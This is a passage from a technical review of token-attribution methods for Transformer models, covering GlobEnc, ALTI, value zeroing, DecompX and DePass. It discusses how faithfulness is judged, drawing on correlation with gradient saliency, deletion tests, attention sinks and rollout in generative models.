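The derivative is a matrix showing how each number in the output vector changes with each number in the input vector. This matrix is multiplied by the input, and the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the result.

On 256 sentences from SST-2, the version with only the first normalization had a considerably lower Pearson correlation with these scores than either GlobEnc's single-layer matrices or the version without normalization. The problem therefore arises within single layers, not only when their matrices are multiplied. Modarressi and colleagues also conclude that GlobEnc's single-layer matrices are more accurate than the partial versions, but they again measure accuracy against a gradient score.

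### What multiplying the layers adds

The next table shows how well the [CLS] scores on SST-2 agree with saliency, both for each layer alone and for the combination of all layers up to that layer.

| Contents of the matrix | Layer 1 | Layer 6 alone | Layer 12 alone | Layers 1–6 combined | Layers 1–12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector lengths | −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual connection | −0.48 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
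| GlobEnc | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Combining the layers raises GlobEnc's correlation from 0.41 to 0.77. For vector lengths without the residual connection, the correlation rises only from 0.40 to 0.44. Within a single layer, the first two versions are almost equal because, in the [CLS] row, the residual connection changes only the score of [CLS] itself and cannot reorder the other tokens. The residual connection matters once the matrices are multiplied, because it determines how much of each word's information stays at its own position until [CLS] draws on it.

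The correlation rises little after the first few layers. Modarressi and colleagues infer that BERT has identified the decisive tokens by then and that the later layers adjust their order only slightly. They add that the prediction may still change.

The multiplication alone could produce the same plateau. If all the rows of the combined matrix are multiples of one another, multiplying by another layer's matrix cannot change the ranking of the tokens. The rows of rollout matrices become more alike with depth, and the same may happen in GlobEnc, although its larger residual contributions should slow this. In an example from Modarressi and colleagues, the final rows for other tokens give high scores to the sentiment words, as the [CLS] row does. One could test this explanation by replacing the matrices of the last six layers with those from an unrelated sentence of the same length. If the correlation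 stayed near 0.77, the plateau would not be evidence of what the later layers contribute.

### Two example sentences

Modarressi and colleagues illustrate GlobEnc with two SST-2 sentences that the model classified correctly. GlobEnc highlights "meaningful" in "a deep and meaningful film" and "waste" in "big fat waste of time". In the first few layers, [CLS] draws mostly on itself, and the scores shift to these words in later layers.

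Modarressi and colleagues offer the heatmaps as evidence of plausibility, and the heatmaps are plausible, but that does not show they are faithful to the model's reasoning. The second example also does little to distinguish GlobEnc from ordinary attention heatmaps, since attention weights highlighted "waste" in Jain and Wallace's film review.

### From correlation to faithfulness

Modarressi and colleagues treat correlation with saliency as a measure of faithfulness. This is justified only if saliency is itself faithful, and Jain and Wallace were careful not to assume that about their own gradient scores.

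Some evidence supports this choice of gradient score. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) evaluated explanation methods on five properties, including faithfulness, which was tested by masking the highest-scoring words. The table shows average scores over all five properties for a fine-tuned BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1.

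| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times embedding, length of the vector | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient times embedding, mean of the dimensions | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

The first row shows the kind of score Modarressi and colleagues used, which was among the best methods on all three datasets. The second row differs only in how it reduces each vector to one number, but it did worse than random scores on film reviews. These averages don't measure faithfulness alone, because one of the five properties is agreement with human annotations.

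Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built a test with a known right answer. They added training examples in which special tokens determined the label. Models trained with these examples classified new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while models trained without them did no better than chance. A faithful method should therefore rank the special tokens at the top.

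In BERT, the length of the gradient alone found the shortcuts with a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding and adding up the dimensions gave a precision of only 0.29 to 0.59. Modarressi and colleagues' score multiplies by the embedding but then takes the length, so neither result applies to it directly. In an LSTM, the ranking of the first two methods was mostly reversed, so a gradient score that works for one model may be a poor standard for another. The same test could evaluate GlobEnc without relying on gradients.

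Comparing GlobEnc with other gradient methods might also have given a different result. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) found a mean Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.43 between established explanation methods for a recurrent classifier but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, leaving out pairs of closely related methods. On SST-2, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both use gradients, had a correlation of 0.05 in DistilBERT, so no ranking could agree closely with both.

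Rank correlation can also be low when methods agree on the words readers notice most. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a film-review sentence in which nearly all the methods highlight "technically", although the average correlation between methods is 0.01.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose GlobEnc and saliency rank ten tokens identically, except that the tokens in first and fifth place have changed places. The squared differences add up to 32, so

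$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{990} = 0.81$$

This is higher than GlobEnc's average on SST-2, yet the two heatmaps would present different words as the most important.

The comparison cannot reveal some weaknesses of GlobEnc because saliency shares them. Like GlobEnc's scores, these saliency scores are lengths, so they do not show which class a word supports. If $y_c$ is a probability and the model has two classes, the saliency scores are the same for "positive" and "negative", because the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites and have the same length.

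*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that gradient scores also use information from the classification layer, which GlobEnc omits. Even a perfect measure of each token's contribution to [CLS] might therefore have a correlation below 1 with gradient scores, and it is unknown how much of the remaining gap is GlobEnc's error.

Modarressi and colleagues compare GlobEnc only with simpler attention-based versions. BERT tends to give rarer words longer transformed vectors, and rare words may also have high saliency for reasons unrelated to how GlobEnc traces information. Correlating saliency with word frequency or embedding length would show how well such simple scores agree with it.

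The comparison's main limitation is that it doesn't test whether removing a word changes the prediction. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) later ran such a test on SST-2 in *DecompX*. GlobEnc and gradient scores performed almost equally well, but both were far behind a newer method. GlobEnc could evidently agree closely with gradients and still miss much of what influenced the prediction.

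### Why not use saliency directly?

Two years before GlobEnc, Bastings and Filippova asked in *The elephant in the interpretability room* why researchers kept using attention to explain predictions. They observed that the goal, often unstated, was to find the input words most relevant to a prediction, and that the intended user was usually a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Saliency methods are designed to find those words, and they typically follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one point in it.

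GlobEnc answers part of this objection because it traces the mixing back to the input words, but it does not follow the whole computation. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. This criticism applies even more strongly to GlobEnc, since if its correlation with saliency reached 1, it would give a developer the same ranking that saliency already provides.

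Modarressi and colleagues reply that the main reason gradients have not replaced attention-based methods is the amount of computation gradients require. They report that computing gradient maps for 256 sentences took about two hours, while GlobEnc and the simpler versions processed the same sentences in 5 seconds.

However, the two hours were for Hidden Token Attribution's layer-by-layer maps, not ordinary saliency. For a 20-token sentence, those maps need a matrix of 768 × 768 derivatives for each of 400 token pairs in each of 12 layers, or about 2.8 billion derivatives. Ordinary saliency needs 20 × 768, or 15,360, and one backward pass computes them all. Bastings and Filippova had already noted that computing the gradient takes one line of code and that a forward and a backward pass are still very fast. GlobEnc avoids the backward pass but needs code written for the particular architecture.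 The reported times are therefore not a reason to prefer GlobEnc for someone who wants only a ranking of the input words.

A better reply is that GlobEnc also shows how much each token draws on every other token at each layer. Ordinary saliency gives one score per input word and does not show how that word's information moved through the model. GlobEnc's layer-by-layer maps can be useful for studying how a model works. For example, *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) uses maps from two related methods to study how speech models combine information from context. Bastings and Filippova consider the role of attention worth studying and accept that attention may be a useful explanation for other users and purposes. They also acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable and that a list of word scores explains a prediction only in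 a narrow sense.

But GlobEnc's main results support a different claim from the one this defence makes. The correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 for BERT-base concern only the final [CLS] row, which is the part that saliency could replace. The evidence on how tokens influence one another within a layer is the comparison on 256 film-review sentences, which also used a gradient as the standard.

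## Deletion tests and the methods that followed GlobEnc

If GlobEnc ranks words correctly, removing its top-ranked words should change the prediction more than removing other words. Deletion tests check this without treating gradients as the standard. In these tests, GlobEnc did better than rollout but worse than several newer methods. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because text with missing words may be unlike anything the model has processed before.

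### What the tests measure

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for a text $x$, and let $r_k$ be the $k\%$ of tokens that an explanation ranks highest. Two common measures are

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}_k = p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{Sufficiency}_k = p(x) - p(r_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the top tokens, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the top tokens, so a low value is good. Researchers average both over several values of $k$.

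The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is also an average drop in probability after removing the top tokens. The curve plots the probability against the share of tokens removed. Accuracy after removal is how often the model still gives the correct answer, so a lower figure is better.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a brilliant but slow film" a 0.80 probability of being positive. The table compares two rankings of the review's words.

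| Top two words | Probability without the top word | Without the top two | With only the top word | AOPC | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant", "film" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.525 | −0.10 |
| "slow", "brilliant" | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The ranking that starts with "slow" scores badly on both measures, although "slow" clearly affects the output. Removing "slow" raises the probability of the predicted class, and a ranking scores well on these measures only by putting words that support that class first. This matters when comparing GlobEnc, which produces unsigned scores, with methods that produce signed ones.

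### ALTI: distance instead of length

*GlobEnc* reported no deletion results. The first came from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, which introduced a competing method called ALTI. Both methods split the output of the attention block, $\tilde z_i$, into one vector per token, $\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}$, and both multiply the resulting matrices across layers. But ALTI scores a token by how close its vector is to the whole output, not by the vector's length:

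$$d_{ij} = \lVert \tilde z_i - \tilde z_{i\leftarrow j} \rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert \tilde z_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert \tilde z_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The paper gives two reasons for the change. First, the tokens' vectors point in many directions, and length doesn't measure direction. Second, Transformers have a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate the length because calculating it squares every entry.

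In the example used to derive GlobEnc, two tokens contributed (1.67, −1.67) and (−0.67, 0.67) to an output of (1, −1). The lengths of these vectors gave the tokens shares of 71% and 29%. ALTI instead sums the absolute differences between each vector and the output, and gives a token no credit if this distance exceeds the sum of the output's absolute values, which is 2 here. The distances are 1.33 and 3.33, so the first token gets all the credit and the second, whose contribution points in the opposite direction from the output, gets none.

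However, closeness to the output is an imperfect measure of contribution. A token that contributed (2, −2) would be at a distance of 2 from the output and would also score zero, even though its vector has a large component in the output's direction.

The table gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency for BERT. The agreement task is to predict whether a masked verb is singular or plural. The method in the second row uses the same vectors as ALTI but measures their lengths, so it is equivalent to GlobEnc without the second half of the layer.

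| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074, 0.270 | 0.090, 0.185 | 0.076, 0.102 | 0.108, 0.292 |
| Vector lengths, first normalization only | 0.134, 0.180 | 0.148, 0.115 | 0.082, 0.057 | 0.273, 0.152 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174, 0.125 | 0.207, 0.117 | 0.118, 0.053 | 0.251, 0.178 |
| Gradient times embedding, length | 0.199, 0.080 | 0.197, 0.056 | 0.081, 0.104 | 0.279, 0.149 |
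| Integrated Gradients, length | 0.223, 0.084 | 0.214, 0.060 | 0.111, 0.024 | 0.315, 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317, 0.044 | 0.308, 0.031 | 0.255, 0.022 | 0.372, 0.088 |

GlobEnc beat rollout on every dataset and did about as well as the gradient score that Modarressi and colleagues had used as their standard. ALTI did considerably better than both.

The second row also casts doubt on correlation with gradients as a guide to faithfulness. Adding the second half of the layer raised GlobEnc's correlation with gradients on SST-2 from −0.21 to 0.77. The same change raised comprehensiveness on SST-2 only from 0.134 to 0.174, and lowered it on verb agreement. The two measures were taken on different fine-tuned models, but if correlation with gradients were a good guide to faithfulness, such a large increase should have come with a larger gain in comprehensiveness.

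Most of ALTI's advantage comes from taking direction into account. With Euclidean distance, comprehensiveness on SST-2 was already 0.300, compared with 0.134 for vector lengths. Switching to absolute differences added only 0.017 in BERT and 0.039 in RoBERTa.

ALTI's scores also agreed more than gradient scores did across ten BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. This agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, since models with different parameters may rely on different words. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) provides better evidence. It tested several methods with normalized versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and ALTI and DecompX performed best.

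Like GlobEnc, ALTI stops at the final [CLS] vector. It leaves out the classification layer and cannot say which class a word supports.

### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced an intervention inside the layer, called value zeroing. To measure how much position $i$ draws on token $j$, it replaces the value vectors of $j$ with zeros in every head, runs the rest of the layer and compares the new output $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ with the original:

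$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde x_i)$$

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do not change. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change those weights, mixing two effects. Because the layer runs again, the score includes the effects of the feed-forward network and the change in the standard deviation, both of which GlobEnc only approximates.

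The researchers tested value zeroing on sentences in which one cue word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT was correct 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards. Value zeroing gave the cue words more weight than the other measures of context mixing did, while raw attention gave them less than random scores would have.

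This is partly a test of plausibility, because it assumes the model uses the word a linguist would. The paper therefore also replaced each word with an unknown-word token and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. The table shows the correlation between that drop and each method's scores, combined across layers by rollout.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
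| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Lengths of weighted vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

GlobEnc did no better than random scores. All the correlations are low, probably in part because they are based on rankings of every word in sentences where only one really matters.

Modarressi and colleagues object that blanking out one word at a time misses redundancy, where several words carry the same information. This objection is weaker here because each sentence has only one cue. But they also found that value zeroing performed poorly in deletion tests on RoBERTa classifiers. They attribute the conflicting results mainly to the blank-out measure, which they consider too simple. They also criticize the reliance on rollout and concede that differences in set-up may have contributed.

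### DecompX: carrying vectors through the model

In *DecompX*, Modarressi and colleagues make three criticisms of GlobEnc and ALTI:

- **Feed-forward network.** Both methods leave its output out of the split because it is non-linear.
- **Rollout.** Both reduce each contribution to one number before combining the layers, which discards what the vector contained.
- **Classification layer.** Neither includes the part of the model that turns the [CLS] vector into a decision.

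DecompX keeps a separate vector for every input token at every position, from the embeddings to the output. If $x_{i\Leftarrow k}$ is the part of position $i$'s vector that comes from input token $k$, these parts always add up to the whole:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i\Leftarrow k}$$

At the start, each position contains only its own token. The attention heads then mix the parts exactly as they mix the full vectors:

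$$z_{i\Leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^h\, x_{j\Leftarrow k}\, W^h$$

where $W^h$ combines the value transformation and the output projection of head $h$. If a position holds (1, 0) from one word and (0, 1) from another, and the next layer keeps only the second entry, DecompX passes on (0, 0) and (0, 1). Only the word whose information survived gets credit, whereas GlobEnc would credit both equally.

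Each entry inside the feed-forward network is a sum $a = \sum_k a_k$ of the tokens' contributions, to which the network applies a non-linear function $f$. DecompX replaces $f$ with a straight line through the origin and the point $(a, f(a))$. Its slope is $\theta = f(a)/a$, so token $k$'s share is $\theta a_k$, and the shares add up to exactly $f(a)$.

Suppose $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2, the sum is 1, the slope is 1 and the tokens keep those contributions. If they contribute 2 and −3, the sum is −1, so the output and the slope are both 0 and neither token gets any credit. Yet without the token that contributed −3, the output would have been 2. A word that works by suppressing an output, as "not" might, can therefore lose credit for it. BERT's smoother function has the same problem, although it would give small amounts instead of zeros.

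**Biases.** The layers also add learned bias vectors that belong to no token. GlobEnc drops most of them, but then the parts no longer add up to the model's output. DecompX divides each bias $b$ among the tokens in proportion to how strongly their vectors align with it, in either direction:

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_{i\Leftarrow k}|}{\sum_{m} |b \cdot z_{i\Leftarrow m}|}$$

For $b = (1, 0)$ and contributions of (3, 0) and (−1, 2), the dot products are 3 and −1, so the tokens take 75% and 25% of the bias. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule, which the model does not require, because it did well in preliminary tests.

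Finally, DecompX passes the parts of the [CLS] vector through the classification layers. Each token gets a positive or negative score for every class, and the scores for a class add up to the model's score for that class before the softmax. Reversing the classification layer would reverse the signs too. In one sentence pair that the model labelled as entailment, GlobEnc and ALTI highlighted "or bolted", but DecompX showed that these words mattered for the contradiction label.

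Scores that add up exactly are not necessarily faithful. DecompX still treats the attention weights and standard deviations as fixed, so a word's score leaves out its effect on them.

### How much better DecompX did, and why

Modarressi and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT classifiers by replacing the highest-ranked tokens with [MASK]. The table gives AOPC and accuracy in per cent, averaged over different shares of masked tokens. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

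| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307, 67.1 | 0.498, 48.1 | 0.342, 64.9 | 0.401, 47.7 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward network | 0.326, 64.9 | 0.533, 45.1 | 0.354, 63.7 | 0.406, 46.9 |
| ALTI | 0.416, 57.7 | 0.515, 45.9 | 0.355, 63.9 | 0.469, 43.3 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.310, 66.7 | 0.544, 44.2 | 0.366, 62.9 | 0.433, 46.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340, 64.5 | 0.579, 40.8 | 0.381, 61.1 | 0.445, 45.2 |
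| DecompX | 0.627, 40.8 | 0.703, 32.6 | 0.453, 57.5 | 0.612, 38.7 |

DecompX outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on every dataset. It also did best when the researchers masked the lowest-ranked tokens first. With only DecompX's top 10% of tokens left, accuracy on SST-2 fell 2.64 points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the next-best vector-based method and 15.6 points for the best gradient method.

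However, every other method in this comparison used unsigned scores, including the gradient methods, which Modarressi and colleagues reduced to lengths. Only DecompX could rank the words that supported the predicted class at the top and those that opposed it at the bottom. In "a brilliant but slow film", an unsigned method scores worse for ranking "slow" highly, even if the word does matter. The accuracy of 40.8% with DecompX on SST-2 suggests that signs made a difference. Guessing would give about 50%, so the masked sentences must often have looked like the opposite class, as expected if the supporting words were gone and the opposing ones remained.

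Modarressi and colleagues removed one part of DecompX at a time, and these ablations help show where the gain comes from. The figures are AOPC scores. Without the classification layer, a token's score is the length of its part of the final [CLS] vector.

| Version | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
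| Without the feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the classification layer | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

The classification layer matters most. Without it, DecompX scored 0.288 on SST-2, below GlobEnc's 0.307, even though it carried full vectors through all the layers. On the other three datasets, it stayed ahead of GlobEnc, including the version with the feed-forward network. As Modarressi and colleagues argue, replacing rollout helps in most cases, but it explains little of DecompX's lead on SST-2.

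Removing the classification layer removes both the signs of the scores and the information about which parts of the [CLS] vector affect the decision. Ranking tokens by the absolute size of DecompX's scores would remove only the signs, which would separate the two effects.

Dividing up the biases made almost no difference to the ranking. Modarressi and colleagues keep the step because the zero point shifts without it, and readers then can't tell which words counted for or against a class.

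They also trained new classifiers on only the top-ranked tokens of each text (the top 20% for single sentences). The new SST-2 classifier reached 92.2% with DecompX's selection, compared with 88.3% with ALTI's and 72.4% with GlobEnc's. Retraining means the shortened texts no longer differ from the classifier's training data. But DecompX selects words that support the original model's prediction, so the selection reveals that prediction. For example, it would select "brilliant" from "a brilliant but slow film" if the original model had predicted positive, and "slow" if it had predicted negative.

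On GlobEnc's own code page, Modarressi and colleagues now direct readers to DecompX as "a more faithful approach".

### DePass: decomposition in generative models

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX only on English text classification and did not have the resources to evaluate large language models. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that generate text. It also splits each vector into parts, keeps the attention weights fixed and carries the parts to the output, where they add up to the score of the next word. The parts can stand for input tokens, attention heads or single neurons.

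The main difference is in the feed-forward network. DePass divides each neuron's output among the tokens with a softmax over their contributions $a_m$ to the neuron's input:

$$\text{share}_m = \frac{\exp(a_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(a_{m'})}$$

Contributions of 3 and −2 give shares of 99.3% and 0.7%. Every share is positive, so the shares can't show that one token raised a neuron's output while another lowered it. The rule also gives positive shares to tokens that contributed nothing. If one token contributed 3 and a hundred others contributed 0, those hundred would together get about 83% of the output.

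Hong and colleagues call the softmax rule heuristic and defend it by its results. On questions about facts, removing the top 10% of tokens reduced the probability of Llama-2-7b's answer by 80.8% with the softmax rule, compared with 59.4% with a rule that divides the output in linear proportion, much as DecompX does. This justification is weak because it makes the deletion test part of the design, so a better score on the same kind of test is later less informative.

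With Llama-2-13b, DePass clearly outperformed the gradient- and attention-based methods tested on comprehensiveness, but only about matched them on sufficiency. Its scores also vary sensibly with the output. For the prompt "The capital of France is", "France" contributes 5.06 to the score of "Paris" but only 1.80 to the score of "known", another possible continuation.

In a more practical test, Hong and colleagues gave models a false statement followed by a question about it. They trained a linear classifier to recognize untruthful content in the models' internal vectors, used DePass to trace that signal back to the input tokens responsible, and masked those tokens. An earlier method, TACS, masks tokens whose own vectors look untruthful. Both methods masked the same number of tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

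| Model and dataset | Question only | With false statement | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 83.6 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better than TACS in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and TACS did better for both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. So tracing a signal to its source can be more useful than looking at where it appears. The comparison is less informative about explanations of ordinary predictions, because each prompt contained a planted falsehood to find.

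### Support or opposition

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, directly tested whether the signs of explanation scores were correct. For each input, they removed the feature with the largest absolute score and recorded the change in the model's confidence. Removing a feature with a positive score should lower confidence, so they counted a violation if confidence rose. They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature.

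Raw attention and attention multiplied by vector length did worst, with violation rates of about 40% for some models that answer questions about images. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients helped most. The table shows the effects of the gradient's sign and size separately.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
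| Weight times sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight times size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method needs to identify the direction of a feature's effect, and the last row supports this. But the size of the gradient reduced violations at least as much as its sign did, even though size doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against the prediction. Some violations must therefore come from ranking the wrong feature first.

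GlobEnc, ALTI and value zeroing were not among the nine methods, but all three give only non-negative scores, so they fail this test whenever the word they score highest opposes the prediction. This is acceptable for a researcher studying how information moves through a model, because a length was never meant to express support. But someone who sees "slow" highlighted next to a positive verdict will probably take it as a reason for that verdict.

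Liu and colleagues found that the standard deletion measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, gave similar scores to samples with many violations and samples with none. They suggest this is because the measures remove so many features at once that an error about the top feature is averaged out.

### Texts the model never saw

Deleting a word may lower a model's confidence because the word mattered or because the model handles damaged text poorly. Modarressi and colleagues replaced deleted words with [MASK] tokens because BERT's pre-training had included them. But Devlin and colleagues masked only about 15% of tokens when they pre-trained BERT, and a deletion test may mask most of a sentence.

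The problem is smaller when researchers compare methods on the same model, because every method's deletions damage the text. But it remains, because removing a verb may produce a stranger sentence than removing a comma.

Whether an explanation passes can even depend on what replaces the removed input. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with filling the gaps with retrieved text, across several languages. With Llama 3.1, attributions that had done well under deletion fell below chance after infilling, to 35.1% for Hindi and 37.3% for Chinese. For GPT-2 in Hindi, the score rose slightly, from 65.4% to 68.8%. In image tests by Jia and colleagues, rollout's lead on wafer maps similarly disappeared when they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero.

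### Controlling how much information remains

One response is to alter the text less severely. Zhao and Shan proposed keeping each word's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise setting it to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test is flawed because methods with higher average scores keep more words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients 18 and value zeroing 8. Random scores therefore did better on sufficiency than Integrated Gradients, at 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better in this version).

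Huang and Chan correct this by raising each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

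In the corrected results, methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remained. On one of the two models, seven established methods averaged between 0.490 and 0.517 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.499 for random scores. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the model needs more context to do the task. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. They also acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still be unlike natural text.

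The deletion test also has two versions, one in which the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text and one in which it keeps the original weights. DecompX and DePass hold the attention weights fixed, so the second version more closely matches what they calculate. A user who wants to know what would have happened without a word needs the first.

Madsen and colleagues propose changing the model instead of the test. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by reconstructing masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, so the model learns to treat a mask as missing information however many tokens are masked. Masking a word to remove it then produces the kind of input the model was trained on. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens and a further 150 billion, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark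 performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

This is the most direct answer to the objection that deletion creates unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way, such as the BERT classifiers used to test GlobEnc. It also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, since masking one of two equally informative words may still leave the model's prediction unchanged.

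## Evidence from large generative models

Modarressi and colleagues tested GlobEnc on BERT classifiers, which process a whole text at once and make one decision about it. Large language models such as Llama and Qwen write text one token at a time, so an explanation has to cover a series of decisions. Since 2025, several research groups have compared explanation methods, including attention rollout but not GlobEnc, on such models.

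### Causal attention and attention sinks

At each step, a generative model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) points out that each step is a classification, so methods designed for classifiers still apply. The vector at the last position takes the role of [CLS].

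Attention in these models is causal, meaning each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The first token can draw only on itself, so its vector contains no information about the rest of the text. Yet it often receives a large share of the attention. Xiao and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called such tokens attention sinks.

The attention sink can be very strong. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured how attention falls with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B. On average, a token 95 positions back received 13% as much attention as a token five positions back, but a token 100 positions back received 367% as much. The paper attributes this jump to the sink, because samples at that distance could include the first token.

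Sinks probably have the same function as [SEP] in BERT, which is to let a head with nothing useful to contribute put its weight where it has little effect. Other researchers have found that the first token's value vector is usually short, so a large weight on it adds little. Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and the model worked almost as well as before. When they removed those tokens from the model's memory, its predictions became far worse. A deletion test could therefore rank a sink as highly important even though the token's meaning is irrelevant.

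In a heatmap of raw weights, a sink can make every other word look unimportant. The usual remedy is to leave out the first token and rescale the rest, but this can also mislead. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token, 0.04 on "waste" and 0.01 on "time". After rescaling, "waste" has 0.8 and appears to dominate, although the head hardly attended to it.

Rollout makes the problem worse. In a causal model, the first row of every matrix that it multiplies is (1, 0, 0, …). Any weight that reaches the first token therefore stays there. If every other position puts a share $s$ of its attention on the first token in each of $L$ layers, and rollout assumes a residual share of one half, the part of the score left for all other tokens is

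$$\left(1 - \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^{L}$$

With 32 layers and $s = 0.5$, only about 0.01% of the score is left for the other tokens. Even with $s = 0.1$, the first token ends up with 81%. Leaving the first token out of the ranking doesn't fully solve the problem, because weight can move only towards the start of the text, which tends to favour early words. GlobEnc's use of vector lengths should reduce the effect of a sink whose value vector is short, but the comparisons did not test this.

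### Two alternatives to rollout

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, suggest other reasons why rollout might fail in generative models. Information from distant tokens weakens over many layers, vectors become more alike, and attention spreads out as texts get longer. Rollout adds up every path between two tokens, including many weak ones. They propose a simpler score, MACS, which uses only the direct attention from the position that is producing the next token.

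In each layer $\ell$, MACS takes the largest weight that any head $h$ gives to input token $i$, then multiplies these values across layers:

$$C_i = \prod_{\ell}\left(0.8\,\max_h a_i^{\ell,h} + 0.2\right)$$

Before this step, MACS spreads any attention on already generated tokens evenly over the input. The added 0.2 prevents one layer with no attention from reducing the score to zero. MACS gives a higher score to steady attention across layers than to a peak in a single layer. In a two-layer model, for example, a word with maximum weights of 0.9 and 0 scores 0.92 × 0.20 = 0.18, while a word with 0.4 in both layers scores 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27.

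AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with the model's score for the generated token and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among each component's inputs until it reaches the words. In a linear step, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a number with a score of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

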